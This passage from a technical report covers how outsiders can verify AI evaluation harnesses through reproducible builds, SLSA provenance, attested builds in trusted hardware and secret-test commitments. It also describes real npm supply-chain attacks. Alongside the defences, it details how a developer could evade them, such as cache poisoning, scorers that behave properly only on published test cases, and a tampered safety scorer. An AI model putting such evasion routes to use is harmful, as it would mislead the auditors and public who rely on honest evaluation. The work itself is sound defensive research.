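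Timestamps alone could explain why no hashes matched. None of the projects had set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, and BuildKit couldn't yet rewrite file times. Suda (2023) announced that feature in *Repro build of Docker images is now much easier (BuildKit v0.13 beta1)* on 24 October 2023, after nearly all of these builds had run. The changed packages are more serious, because no timestamp setting would have prevented them. In a harness, a new version of a parsing library could change how the scorer reads an answer.

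Malka and colleagues also checked whether following common advice on writing Dockerfiles helped. The effect was statistically significant but small. The rules explained about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 27% of the variation in how many files differed. Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did somewhat better, and 106 of 121 still built. The advice they tested mostly asks for version numbers and tidy images, which is much looser than pinning every input by hash. The finding that ordinary good practice isn't enough therefore doesn't mean that strict pinning fails. Dangerzone's nightly rebuilds are evidence that strict pinning can work, at least for one small image that a team monitors.

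Old inputs also have to remain available. Malka and colleagues identified the original registry location of 3,620 images, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. A digest identifies a file but doesn't preserve it, so whoever publishes an approved harness should also keep copies of its base image and packages.

### Nix, Bazel, Yocto and StageX

A Dockerfile doesn't stop a command from downloading whatever it likes, so a forgotten pin causes no error. Other build tools make the inputs explicit to varying degrees, and all of these can produce container images:

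| Tool | How it controls inputs | Main drawback for a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile | The author pins each input by hand | Omissions go unnoticed |
| Nix | Each package declares its inputs, and the build has no network access except for downloads with a known hash | It has its own language, and ready-made Python packages may need adapting |
| Bazel | Each build step declares its files, and downloads can carry a hash | It may use the host machine's compiler unless the developer configures another |
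| Yocto | Recipes build a whole Linux system from source, including the kernel | Builds are long, and a small harness rarely needs so much |
| StageX | Its packages are container images that several maintainers rebuild and sign | Its selection is limited, and it uses a C library with which many ready-made Linux binaries don't work |

Yocto and Nix can also build the disk image for a complete virtual machine, which is useful when the hardware measures the kernel along with the harness. A team that already writes Dockerfiles needs the least retraining with StageX, because it can use StageX packages directly in a Dockerfile.

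There is more evidence for Nix than for the others. Nix gives each package a name that includes a hash of all its inputs, sets fixed file timestamps, and runs the build in a sandbox, where an undeclared dependency usually causes a failure. Malka and colleagues cite their earlier study as showing that Nix can achieve bit-for-bit builds on a large scale. But the hash covers only the build's inputs, so a compiler that uses random numbers could still produce different files under the same name. Trail of Bits says that reproducibility can't be guaranteed even with Nix and recommends continuous testing.

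Misusing Nix can also remove most of its benefits. Intel built its SGX development kit and its own enclaves with Nix inside a Docker container. Trail of Bits reproduced the result, but found that Intel hadn't pinned the container image, had picked dependencies by hand from a store of prebuilt packages, and had run the build in a development shell without Nix's usual sandbox. Outsiders could get the same bytes as Intel but couldn't trace all of them to source.

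### GPU libraries without source

Some parts of a harness cannot be traced to public source code. Software that runs a language model on NVIDIA graphics processors normally uses NVIDIA's libraries for matrix arithmetic and neural networks, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, which the company distributes only as binaries. One project in Solarin's sample, a Python package for running language models, builds on NVIDIA's image `nvidia/cuda:12.5.1-devel-ubuntu22.04`. Replacing that tag with a digest would give every build the same libraries, and the finished image could then be reproducible bit for bit. But the build would still only copy the libraries, which nobody outside NVIDIA can compile.

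The corrected Python Dockerfile also starts from a base image, Debian packages and Python packages that are already built. Most of these have public source, so a sceptic can try to rebuild them separately. According to Drexel and colleagues, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's then-current release for standard PC processors were reproducible in November 2023. Intel's development kit could also be rebuilt. Its enclave build downloaded a precompiled copy without checking a hash, but Intel had published the source, so Trail of Bits and other volunteers could package it in Nix and build it themselves. Users of cuBLAS can't build that library from source.

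An outsider who rebuilds such an image can therefore confirm only that the harness code comes from the reviewed commit and that the GPU libraries match the listed digests. If those digests also match NVIDIA's own downloads, the developer hasn't swapped in a modified library. The outsider still has to trust NVIDIA that its files do what its documentation describes. Testers can compare the libraries' results with the same calculations on a CPU, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only with inputs they didn't try.

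Running the model on ordinary processors, as Schnabl and colleagues did in their enclave, avoids these libraries but is very slow for large models. Putting the scorer in its own image is a precaution that avoids this slowdown. In the 200-task example, deciding whether a timeout counts as a refusal doesn't require a GPU, so outsiders could rebuild the scorer's image without any closed NVIDIA code. Only the image that generates the model's answers would then contain the binary-only libraries. A tampered library in that image could still turn a harmful answer into a refusal, and an untampered scorer would count it as safe.

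## What signed build provenance records and proves

Signed build provenance can give people who don't rebuild a harness image a reason to believe that it came from the reviewed commit. Few people will rebuild an image themselves, and many images differ from one build to the next. The build system records the source and instructions it used and the digest of the resulting image, then signs the record. An outsider can check the signature in seconds, but has to trust the build system and the people who run it.

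### A record for the 200-task harness

Most provenance combines two formats. in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of software production, defines a general signed statement about files, called an attestation. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the statement should contain when it describes a build. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends putting the statement in a signed envelope in a format called DSSE. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows that this envelope has three fields: the encoded statement (the payload), the payload's type, and a list of signatures.

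Suppose the developer of the invented harness builds its image with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's machines. The decoded payload might look like this, with short labels in place of the long identifiers and digests of a real record:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "harness", "digest": { "sha256": "71be..." } }
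  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "example-lab/harness",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.0",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "harness source", "digest": { "gitCommit": "3fa8..." } },
        { "name": "python base image", "digest": { "sha256": "c20d..." } }
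      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-1187",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-02T09:14:05Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-02T09:19:41Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line gives the version of the statement format. The `subject` lists the files the attestation is about, here one image. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* requires a digest for each file but makes the name optional, and software matches files to attestations by digest alone. An edited image has a different digest, so naming it "harness" doesn't connect it to this record. The `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and the `predicate` contains the claim. A vulnerability scan of the same image could use the same outer structure with a different predicate type.

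The predicate follows the SLSA provenance format. The `buildType` identifies a template that explains how to run the build and read the parameters. The `externalParameters` are the repository, tag and workflow file that the platform's user chose. Some records also have `internalParameters` for settings that the platform controls, which can help with a rebuild. Verifiers don't need to check those because they already trust the platform.

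The `resolvedDependencies` field lists what the build fetched. The first entry gives the commit that the tag pointed to during this build, since somebody may be able to move a tag such as v1.0. The second gives the base image's digest. The Debian and Python packages belong in the list too, but under SLSA, platforms need to complete it only as far as they can, so the build may have used packages that the list omits.

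The `builder` entry identifies the build platform. SLSA defines the platform to include all the software, hardware and staff that a reader has to trust to run the build faithfully and record it correctly. The last three values are the run's number, which helps readers find its logs, and its start and finish times.

The record takes an outsider only from image 71be to commit 3fa8, which somebody still has to review.

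### What the three Build levels require

The developer could have typed this record by hand. SLSA therefore grades build platforms by how difficult they make it to produce a false one. Version 1.2 has three levels above zero, which SLSA's *Build* page summarizes:

| Build level | Main requirement | What it addresses | Example with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes | The developer accidentally builds from an unfinished branch |
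| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | Somebody replaces the image in the registry |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build | An earlier build leaves an altered parsing library in a shared cache |

At level 2, the platform must have some control to stop its users from tampering with the provenance, but the control can be weak. The SLSA specification says that an attack at this level may be easy, and that the level should deter mainly people who have something to lose if caught. It also lets the user's own build steps fill in optional fields, including the resolved dependencies, where the commit appears. An outsider who doubts the developer therefore can't rely on the commit, because the developer's script may have written it.

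SLSA Level 3 requires the platform to generate or verify the provenance fields. The main exception is the digest of the output, which the build steps may report. SLSA accepts this because a build can always copy a ready-made file from its input to its output, so proof that the build "produced" a file would add little. Platforms should document any other field that users can fill in, and a careful verifier would check whether the commit is one of them.

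Even level 3 covers fewer threats than an evaluation needs it to. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't change the source repository, and it explicitly excludes organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. In an AI evaluation, the party outsiders have reason to doubt is the developer, who controls both the repository and the workflow. The developer could write a workflow that downloads a finished image from its own server and publishes it. The platform would run this workflow securely and sign an accurate record at level 3. The auditor therefore has to read `release.yml` as carefully as the scorer's code.

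SLSA level 3 does not require a reproducible build. A harness image with a mutable base-image tag and unpinned packages can have level 3 provenance, yet a rebuild next week can produce a different digest. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that asked for pinned dependencies, no undeclared inputs and reproducible builds. According to the specification, these requirements may or may not return. They were left out because some builds are hard to make reproducible, and because owners of closed code would have to show it to several independent rebuilders or pay for several independent build systems. Each level also covers only one build, so a level 3 image can start from a base image with no provenance.

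The choice of platform matters as much as the level, since level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the platform. If the developer runs its own build service, the signature adds little assurance beyond the developer's own claim. GitHub is more independent of most AI developers, though not of Microsoft, which owns it. GitHub states that its attestations reach only level 2 by default, but a project can reach level 3 by building through a reusable workflow, a shared build script that the project calls instead of writing its own. This moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow (SLSA, 2026). For an evaluation harness, the auditor or another outside body should control that workflow.

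### What the Source track adds

The Build levels cover what happens once a commit exists. Version 1.2 added a separate track for how the commit was made, and SLSA's *Source* page defines the track's four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the service that hosts the repository keeps the full history of a protected branch and issues a record for each new commit, showing who made the change, when, and under which rules. The host also has to block Git's "force push", which lets a user replace a branch's history. Level 3 adds evidence that the host continuously enforced the organization's rules, such as a requirement that every change pass certain tests. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to each change.

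The protected history could help an auditor a good deal. Suppose the developer edits the timeout rule on Monday, runs the evaluation, and restores the old rule on Tuesday. With a level 2 history, both changes stay on the branch, where anyone with access can see them. However, the guarantee covers only changes made after the branch joins the scheme, and the organization may remove content for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public trace.

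Two-person review is much weaker than an audit. The organization chooses its own trusted people, so both can be employees, and it can exempt automated accounts. SLSA requires reviewers to cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. Counting a timeout as a refusal isn't a security flaw, so a review can meet that requirement without checking for it. Level 4 makes it harder for an employee to change the scorer alone, but it wouldn't stop managers who wanted the change.

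### Signing with a ten-minute certificate

A thief who steals a long-lived signing key from a build server can sign false records until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source project whose service GitHub uses to sign attestations, avoids storing such keys. It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for tokens in which one service vouches for an identity to another. While a workflow runs, GitHub can give it a token stating which workflow and repository it belongs to. Signing then takes four steps:

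1. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory.
2. It sends the public key and proof of its identity to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the identity and issues a certificate that ties it to the key. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
3. The program signs the attestation. It never writes the private key to disk, and Sigstore never receives it.
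4. The program stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log, as evidence that it signed before the certificate expired.

Someone who checks the image two years later can still use the expired certificate, because the log entry shows when the signing took place. They need only Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key, which Sigstore distributes through a protected update system, so they don't have to obtain the developer's public key.

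Under this arrangement, the signer has to protect an identity instead of a key. Sigstore's *Security model* lists a compromised OIDC identity or provider among the cases that its guarantees don't cover. An attacker who steals a workflow's token can obtain a genuine certificate and sign with it before it expires ten minutes later.

### What a verifier checks

Suppose the auditor has announced that it reviewed commit 3fa8 of `example-lab/harness`, including the workflow file. An outsider downloads the image and its attestation and makes these checks:

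1. Verify the signature on the envelope, the certificate behind it and the log entry.
2. Check that the signer and the `builder` entry form a pair that the outsider already trusts, and up to which level. GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions, for example, but a GitHub signature on a record from Google's build service should fail.
3. Compute the image's digest and compare it with the subject, 71be.
4. Check the predicate type and build type, so that the remaining fields have the expected meaning.
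5. Compare the repository, the workflow file and any other external parameters with the expected ones, and reject any that are unfamiliar.
6. Compare the commit with 3fa8.
7. Repeat the process for the base image and other dependencies, as far as they have provenance.

SLSA's list of values that every verifier should compare includes the repository but not the commit. That suits ordinary software, whose users want new versions without having to approve each one. An evaluation needs the commit checked too, because the auditor read one snapshot and the next commit may change the timeout rule.

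GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command checks signatures and origins. The user must supply at least the expected owner or repository, and can also specify the repository that holds a reusable workflow. Supplying only the owner would not be enough here, because the developer could build an edited harness in another of its repositories.

Here is what the outsider would find if the developer tried to pass off a changed scorer, assuming a builder at level 3:

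| What the developer does | What the checks show |
|---|---|
| Builds the edited harness on its own server | No valid signature from a trusted builder |
| Commits the edit to the official repository and builds it with the usual workflow | Everything matches except the commit |
| Publishes the edited image with the original image's attestation | The image's digest differs from the subject |
| Adds a build parameter that changes the timeout rule | An unfamiliar external parameter |
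| Gets a workflow past the auditor that downloads the scorer from the developer's server | Everything matches |

In the last row, a closer reading of the workflow would have exposed the download. A rebuild might have exposed it too. The developer's server would have to send the edited scorer to everyone who rebuilt the image, or their digests wouldn't match the published one, and any of them could open the scorer and find the edit.

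### Attacks on npm in 2026

In March 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Datadog Security Labs found in the registry's data that version 1.14.0 had come from the project's GitHub workflow, while the malicious 1.14.1 came directly from a user's session. According to VentureBeat, the malicious versions had no provenance, and npm had no rule to reject them for lacking it. The first check on the outsider's list would have stopped this attack, but ordinary installations didn't run that check during the three hours the malicious versions were available.

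Two months later, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance. *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development libraries. The attackers published all 84 versions within about six minutes on 11 May.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarizes the project's own account. A day earlier, the attacker had copied the TanStack Router repository and proposed a harmless-looking change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the main project's permissions. The attacker's code used those permissions to put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also read. When the maintainers merged unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded the altered files.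 The malicious code then read the workflow's OIDC token from the machine's memory and published the packages directly. The malware stole passwords and keys from people who installed it and used them to infect other packages. SLSA puts the total number of compromised packages at more than 170, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The attestations on the TanStack packages would have passed all the main checks. They had valid signatures, the expected builder, the right repository, workflow and branch, and matching digests. Comparing the commit with a reviewed one would probably not have exposed the attack, because the attacker changed the cache and not the source.

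Several reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance, which would have seriously undermined SLSA. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a platform meeting level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. SLSA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its specification explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in another's cache. GitHub's June announcement, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), describes how the company closed this route by removing write access to the main cache from workflows that outsiders can trigger.

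SLSA also concedes that no policy applied to the attestations themselves could have exposed the attack, but it suggests two checks that might have. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared while they were running, so an alarm for that combination would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same commit wouldn't have loaded the poisoned cache, so if TanStack's builds are reproducible, the rebuilt packages would have differed from the published ones. Outside researchers noticed the malware after about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for far longer if it hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

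In August, attackers got valid provenance more simply, by taking over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library, and putting their code in the official repository. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, reports that they then made a release through GitHub Actions. The package had come from the recorded commit. GitHub displayed a "verified" badge on that commit, but Snyk explains that the badge proves that GitHub signed the commit, not that the maintainer approved the change. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, an advisory from the country's cybersecurity agency, recommends provenance controls among other defences, but a control that checked only for valid provenance would have let this release through.

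A rebuild wouldn't have caught this attack either, since anyone who built the malicious commit would have got the malicious package. Comparing the commit with a list of reviewed commits would have caught it. Few users of npm packages have such a list, but the auditor of an evaluation harness does. Two-person review at Source level 4 might also have blocked the change, if the stolen account couldn't turn off the review requirement.

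### When to rely on provenance and when to rebuild

Provenance is the build system's claim about where an image came from, and an independent rebuild tests that claim. The TanStack and keyv attacks show why an outsider needs to compare the commit as well as rebuild. An outsider who only compared the commit would have accepted the TanStack packages, and one who only rebuilt keyv from its latest source would have accepted keyv.

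If a rebuild from the reviewed commit gives the published digest, the outsider does not need to trust the original builder. Even if the developer made the image on a laptop and kept no records, the bytes are still the ones that the reviewed source produces. This is the stronger evidence, and it may be all that anyone needs for a small scorer with pinned dependencies. The rebuilder must be independent, however. SLSA warns that if all rebuilders run the same pipeline software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise them all.

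Provenance is the only evidence available for the many images that nobody can rebuild exactly, and a signed record remains valid even after old packages have disappeared. Provenance can be enough when the outsider trusts the platform, the platform meets level 3 and doesn't belong to the developer, and an auditor has read both the workflow and the code. It's a weak basis for an important decision if any of those conditions is missing.

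When a build is also reproducible, its signed provenance gives an outside rebuilder the commit, the parameters and at least some of the dependencies, which they would otherwise have to guess. If the digests of the two builds don't match, the record can help explain why. A different base image would suggest an innocent cause, but a mismatch despite identical recorded inputs would deserve a closer look. An attacker who wanted to escape detection would have to corrupt the original build platform and the rebuilder in the same way.

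Most outsiders can benefit without building anything themselves. SLSA allows a platform to generate provenance for an existing artifact by rebuilding it later, so an auditor who reproduces the harness image on suitable infrastructure can publish a second signed record. Outsiders would then have records from two separate builders, both linking commit 3fa8 to image 71be.

Neither reproducible builds nor signed provenance detects malicious code in a dependency. If a pinned parsing library contains such code, the original build and the rebuild will both include it, and the provenance will at best list the library's digest. Outsiders can't rebuild secret scoring code, so they would have to trust the build platform's operators completely unless protected hardware signed the build record.

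## Attested builds for code that cannot be published or rebuilt

An attested build runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a record of the build's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can then connect an image to its source without repeating the build or trusting the people who run the build machine. This helps with evaluation software that has to stay secret or that nobody can build deterministically with reasonable effort.

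Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild programs that run in TEEs and couldn't reproduce 17 of the projects. Special versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB create a new security certificate during every build, and the hardware measurement covers that certificate, so the measurement changes each time. The SGX program of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, contains secret material that outsiders don't have. For 11 of the 17 projects, the researchers never learned the cause. They examined one of these, Mystikos, by hand and found that its digest depended on the name of the build folder and on the disk's file system. The digest still didn't match after they restored the original folder name.

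None of the identified causes was inherently hard to remove, and better documentation would have fixed most of them. An attested build is therefore often a way to avoid this work, not the only option. It also wouldn't help the two projects that no longer compile because a dependency has disappeared, since a build inside a TEE would need that dependency too.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Public benchmark questions, answers or scoring code may end up in a model's training data, and the model's score will then partly reflect what it has memorized. An evaluator who keeps them secret to prevent this can't invite the public to rebuild the harness.

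### How Kettle builds an image

Kettle is an open-source build tool from the company Confidential.ai. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a process that would work like this for the harness in the 200-task example:

1. The developer commits the source code together with a lockfile, which fixes every dependency to one version and one digest.
2. On the developer's machine, Kettle hashes all the declared inputs and arranges the digests in a Merkle tree. The Git commit comes first, then the lockfile, the dependencies in alphabetical order, and finally the compiler and other build tools. Because the order never changes, anyone with the same inputs gets the same top digest.
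3. The host starts a new confidential virtual machine that contains Kettle and little else. Kettle fetches the source and dependencies and stops if any of them has an unexpected digest.
4. Kettle runs the project's ordinary build commands and hashes the resulting image.
5. Kettle writes a provenance record in the SLSA format. The record contains the top digest of the Merkle tree, the digests of the inputs and outputs, and a random number from whoever requested the build.
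6. Kettle puts the SHA-256 digest of the record in the first 32 bytes of the attestation report's 64-byte field and the random number in the other 32. The processor then signs the report.

The processor's signature on the report also protects the record, because changing the record would change its digest. A build script has no separate signing key or token to steal, as it did in the TanStack attack. If the list of dependencies is confidential, the developer can use the Merkle tree to prove that one particular library was among the inputs, publishing only the digests needed to recompute the top digest.

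Someone who downloads the image makes three checks, all on their own computer:

1. The report has a valid signature that leads back to AMD or Intel, its launch measurement belongs to an accepted release of Kettle, and the random number matches the build request.
2. The SHA-256 digest of the record equals the first 32 bytes of the report's data field.
3. The digest of the image matches an output in the record.

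As with other provenance, the outsider also has to check that the commit in the record is the reviewed one, 3fa8. It doesn't matter if two builds of that commit produce different images, because each image has its own record.

The current release of Kettle protects the build from the host, but it has less protection against the project's own build commands, which run in the same virtual machine. Arko and Asad list a sandbox between the two as future work. Without one, a hostile build script that took control of the machine might be able to alter the record before the processor signed its digest. They also list blocking network access in the kernel after Kettle has loaded the inputs. For now, a script may be able to download code that never appears in the record, so the auditor has to read the build script too.

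Another weakness is that Git identifies source code with SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a dishonest developer might show the auditor one scorer and build another under the same commit. Kettle records the digest of the file tree as well as that of the commit, which probably adds little protection, though Arko and Asad argue that it makes the attack harder. Git computes the tree's digest from the files' digests and the commit's digest from the tree's, so swapping two files with the same digest would leave both unchanged. Arko and Asad also suggest hashing every source file with a newer function, which would solve the problem.

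In *Attestable Build Chain*, Muto and Suzaki (2026) record more of what happens during a build. Their confidential virtual machine logs the digests of the files and tools the build actually uses, and the hardware's report covers the log. In their tests, verification failed when an unexpected tool's digest didn't match the expected ones. They tried the system on four open-source projects, and each needed small changes to its build files. The build took 80–97% of the total time, and most of the rest went on logging. They recommend the method for releases, not for the many builds developers run while they work.

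### The bootstrap problem

A verifier who accepts a Kettle record needs to know the launch measurement of a genuine Kettle machine. If the verifier takes that value from Confidential.ai, a version of Kettle designed to write false records would pass every check. Building Kettle inside an older Kettle machine doesn't help, because the verifier would then need the older machine's measurement, and so on back to the first machine.

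Kettle avoids this loop with a reproducible build. Its developers build each release with the StageX tools, then assemble the virtual machine's image from that release and a public recipe. Anyone can repeat both steps, calculate the launch measurement, and add it to a list of accepted values, or they can use a signed list from a third party they trust. Arko and Asad contrast this with two earlier systems. Automata Network's tool for Amazon's enclaves doesn't specify how a verifier gets a trustworthy measurement, and a 2025 design by Hugenroth and three colleagues recommends reproducible builds for the first image but leaves them to future work.

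An attested build therefore still depends on a reproducible build, but only of the build tool. Kettle's developers do the difficult work once per release, and every project that uses Kettle benefits.

SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would bring similar rules to hosted build services. At its highest level, trusted hardware attests the build machine, and the producer of the machine's image publishes signed reference values for the bootloader, kernel, build program and file system. The draft also lets the producer keep the image private and publish a signed statement of its expected digest. For an AI evaluation, a private image would bring back the bootstrap problem, since outsiders couldn't compute the digest themselves.

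Physical control of the build machine matters as well. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail that extracts signing keys from current TEEs with less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer with such a key could forge any build record, so Imamura recommends hardware that belongs to a neutral party, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the result. Arni (2025), in *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds*, ran attested builds at garnix, a build service, and advises people to accept records only from machines held by organizations they trust. Arni also advises building everything twice, once on AMD and once on Intel hardware, with different cloud providers. The attested builds were slower and more expensive than ordinary ones, and garnix didn't plan to offer them to all its customers soon. In May 2026 the company announced that it was closing the service and publishing its code.

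### Building secret source code

In Kettle's ordinary mode, the host receives the source code in readable form, so this mode is unsuitable for a secret scorer. Kettle also has a confidential mode, in which the code's owner tests the machine before sending the code. The owner sends a random number, which the host must enter in the virtual machine's launch settings. The processor includes these settings in every report. After starting, the machine creates an encryption key and requests a report whose data field contains a digest of the public key and the same random number.

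This report lets the owner confirm that the machine runs a known release of Kettle, that the host started it for this request, and that the encryption key belongs to the machine. If any check fails, the owner stops without having revealed any code. Otherwise, the owner sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Kettle builds the source and produces the usual record, and outsiders make the same three checks as before.

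For secret code, however, those checks link the image only to a source digest, not to code that the outsider can read.

### Auditing source code that nobody can read

Imamura's "Attestable Audit" is meant to supply this missing information. The developer gives the secret source to two programs that run in TEEs. A builder certifies which image the source produces, and an auditing program certifies the source's results in automated checks. Both certificates contain the source's digest, so an outsider can link those results to the image. The similarly named "Attestable Audits" by Schnabl and colleagues is a different scheme, which tests an AI model rather than software.

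Imamura uses this notation, with brief explanations added here:

```
h_X = H(X)       digest of X
m_X = meas(X)    measurement that the hardware reports for X
AR_X(d)          attestation report from program X, with d in its data field

S                source code (secret)
B                image built from S (secret)
Conf_Bld         build settings (secret)
Conf_Aud         audit settings, such as tools, rules and prompts (public)
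Aux              extra input for the audit, such as a formal proof (secret)
Verdict          results of the audit (public)

Build certificate    d_Bld = (h_S, h_Conf_Bld, m_B)
                     R_Bld = AR_Bld(H(d_Bld))

Audit certificate    d_Aud = (h_S, h_Conf_Bld, h_Aux, Conf_Aud, Verdict)
                     R_Aud = AR_Aud(H(d_Aud))
```

H and meas have separate symbols because their values usually differ, as they do for a container image. Each certificate has two parts, the report *R* and the list *d*. The list is too long for the report's data field, so *R* holds only the list's digest, and the developer sends the list separately.

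The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gives S to the builder and the auditing program and receives the two certificates.
2. The developer installs B on the machine that will run it.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The machine that runs B sends the verifier an ordinary attestation report containing its measurement, m.
5. The verifier works out the builder's measurement from its public code, compares it with the one in R_Bld, checks the report's signature, and confirms that the data field holds H(d_Bld).
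6. The verifier does the same for the auditing program, using R_Aud and d_Aud.
7. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same h_S and h_Conf_Bld, and that m_B equals m.

Step 7 stops a developer from combining the audit of an honest scorer with the build of an edited one. The bootstrap problem arises again in steps 5 and 6, so the builder and the auditing program must themselves be reproducible from public source, or at least available as public binaries. Only S, B, the build settings and the extra input stay secret.

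Imamura's prototype covers a small part of this. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave, where it checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, an open-source security scanner for Python. It then puts digests of the results and of the script in the enclave's report. The prototype shows that ordinary audit tools can produce a certificate inside a TEE, but it doesn't include the builder or the verifier's side of the procedure.

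### A secret scorer for the 200 tasks

Suppose the scorer in the 200-task example is secret because it contains sample answers to the dangerous requests. A clean Bandit result would give no one a reason to trust the score.

A behavioural test would be more useful. The public audit settings could include 200 invented transcripts, made up of 148 refusals, 12 harmful answers and 40 timeouts, and the auditing program could run the scorer on them. The original scorer would return 74% and the edited one 94%, so outsiders would learn how the scorer handles timeouts without reading its code.

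The developer could respond with a scorer that recognizes the published transcripts and behaves properly only on those. This would be much harder if the auditing program generated new transcripts at random after hashing the scorer. A formal proof that no timeout can count as safe would rule out such a scorer, provided the public definitions of "timeout" and "safe" are right. The developer could supply the proof as Aux, and the auditing program would check it without revealing it. Imamura also suggests review by an AI model, which could handle questions that are hard to state formally, though a developer might write code to mislead that model. The regulator should name the checks it wants beforehand, because the developer could otherwise run many and show only the favourable results.

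A scorer in a single Python file doesn't need a build certificate, since the file runs as written. The public harness could hash the file when loading it and include the digest in the signed results, and outsiders would compare that digest with h_S in the audit certificate. Imamura describes the same arrangement for secret model weights on a server whose code is public. But the libraries the scorer imports need their own digests, because an audit of the file doesn't cover them.

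An audit certificate could also cover the secret test code in Schnabl et al.'s protocol, which would give the public some evidence beyond the regulator's word.

### Commitments to secret test data

An auditor can commit to a secret file by publishing its digest before the test, but a plain digest doesn't always keep the file secret. Suppose a test has ten public multiple-choice questions with four options each, and only the answer key is secret. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible keys. Anyone who knows the file's format can hash them all in seconds on an ordinary computer and see which one matches. A settings file with a single unknown yes-or-no entry would take at most two attempts.

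The usual remedy is to hash the file together with a random value called a salt:

```
commitment = SHA-256(salt, secret data)
```

*RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for revealing selected parts of a signed document, specifies this method. It recommends a salt of 128 random bits, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Without the salt, even someone who has the correct answer key can't confirm that it matches the commitment. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the data and the salt, and anyone can then repeat the calculation.

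The standard requires a different salt for each item. In the 200-task example, the auditor would publish 200 commitments, one for each request, and send the requests and salts to the harness inside the TEE. The harness would recompute the commitments and put a digest of the whole list in its results. If the developer later complained that request 57 was unfair, the auditor could reveal that request and its salt and keep the other 199 secret. If all the requests shared one salt, revealing it would let people test guesses about the other requests against the published commitments.

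The auditor should also reuse the same salts in later evaluations. A new salt would change the commitment even if the request were the same, so outsiders couldn't tell whether two models had taken the same test.

Imamura's scheme needs similar care, because h_S is a plain digest and the paper assumes that the source is too unpredictable to guess. A short scorer may be guessable, especially if an earlier version is public and only one line has changed. The developer could prevent this by adding a comment with 32 random hexadecimal characters (128 bits) to the file before hashing it.

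### Zero-knowledge compilation

Attested builds and audits require trust in the chip maker. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) uses a mathematical proof instead of a hardware signature. The compiler runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes other software and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The machine records every instruction and memory access, turns the record into a large system of equations, and generates a proof that the equations hold. Producing a false proof should be computationally infeasible.

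The person who compiles the code (the prover) agrees with the verifier on a compiler and its digest. The prover then compiles the program and publishes a receipt with the proof, the digest of the source code, and the compiled output. The verifier hashes the source, compares the result with the digest in the receipt, and checks the proof against the agreed compiler. The researchers tested swapping the compiler, editing the source or the output, and reusing a receipt for another file, and the verifier rejected the receipt every time.

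They measured the costs on 252 C files with a small educational compiler called ChibiCC. The times are medians:

| Files | Ordinary compilation | Compilation with proof | Checking the proof | Largest receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random programs | 0.009 s | 79 s | 50 s | 114 MB |
| 31 files from OpenSSL | 0.002 s | 81 s | 49 s | 2.7 MB |
| 21 files from libsodium | 0.002 s | 82 s | 49 s | 9.2 MB |

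The verifier in Ron and Monperrus's prototype has both the source and the compiler, so it could compile the file again in a few milliseconds. Checking the proof took thousands of times longer, though they stress that checking a proof is faster than producing one. The method would save time only for programs that take more than about a minute to compile, and proofs for those programs currently take very long to produce. Producing the proof for the largest test file, 83 KB of source code, took over 16 minutes. At that rate, 10 MB of C code would take about 33 hours, and proofs for a compiler that optimizes its output would probably take longer.

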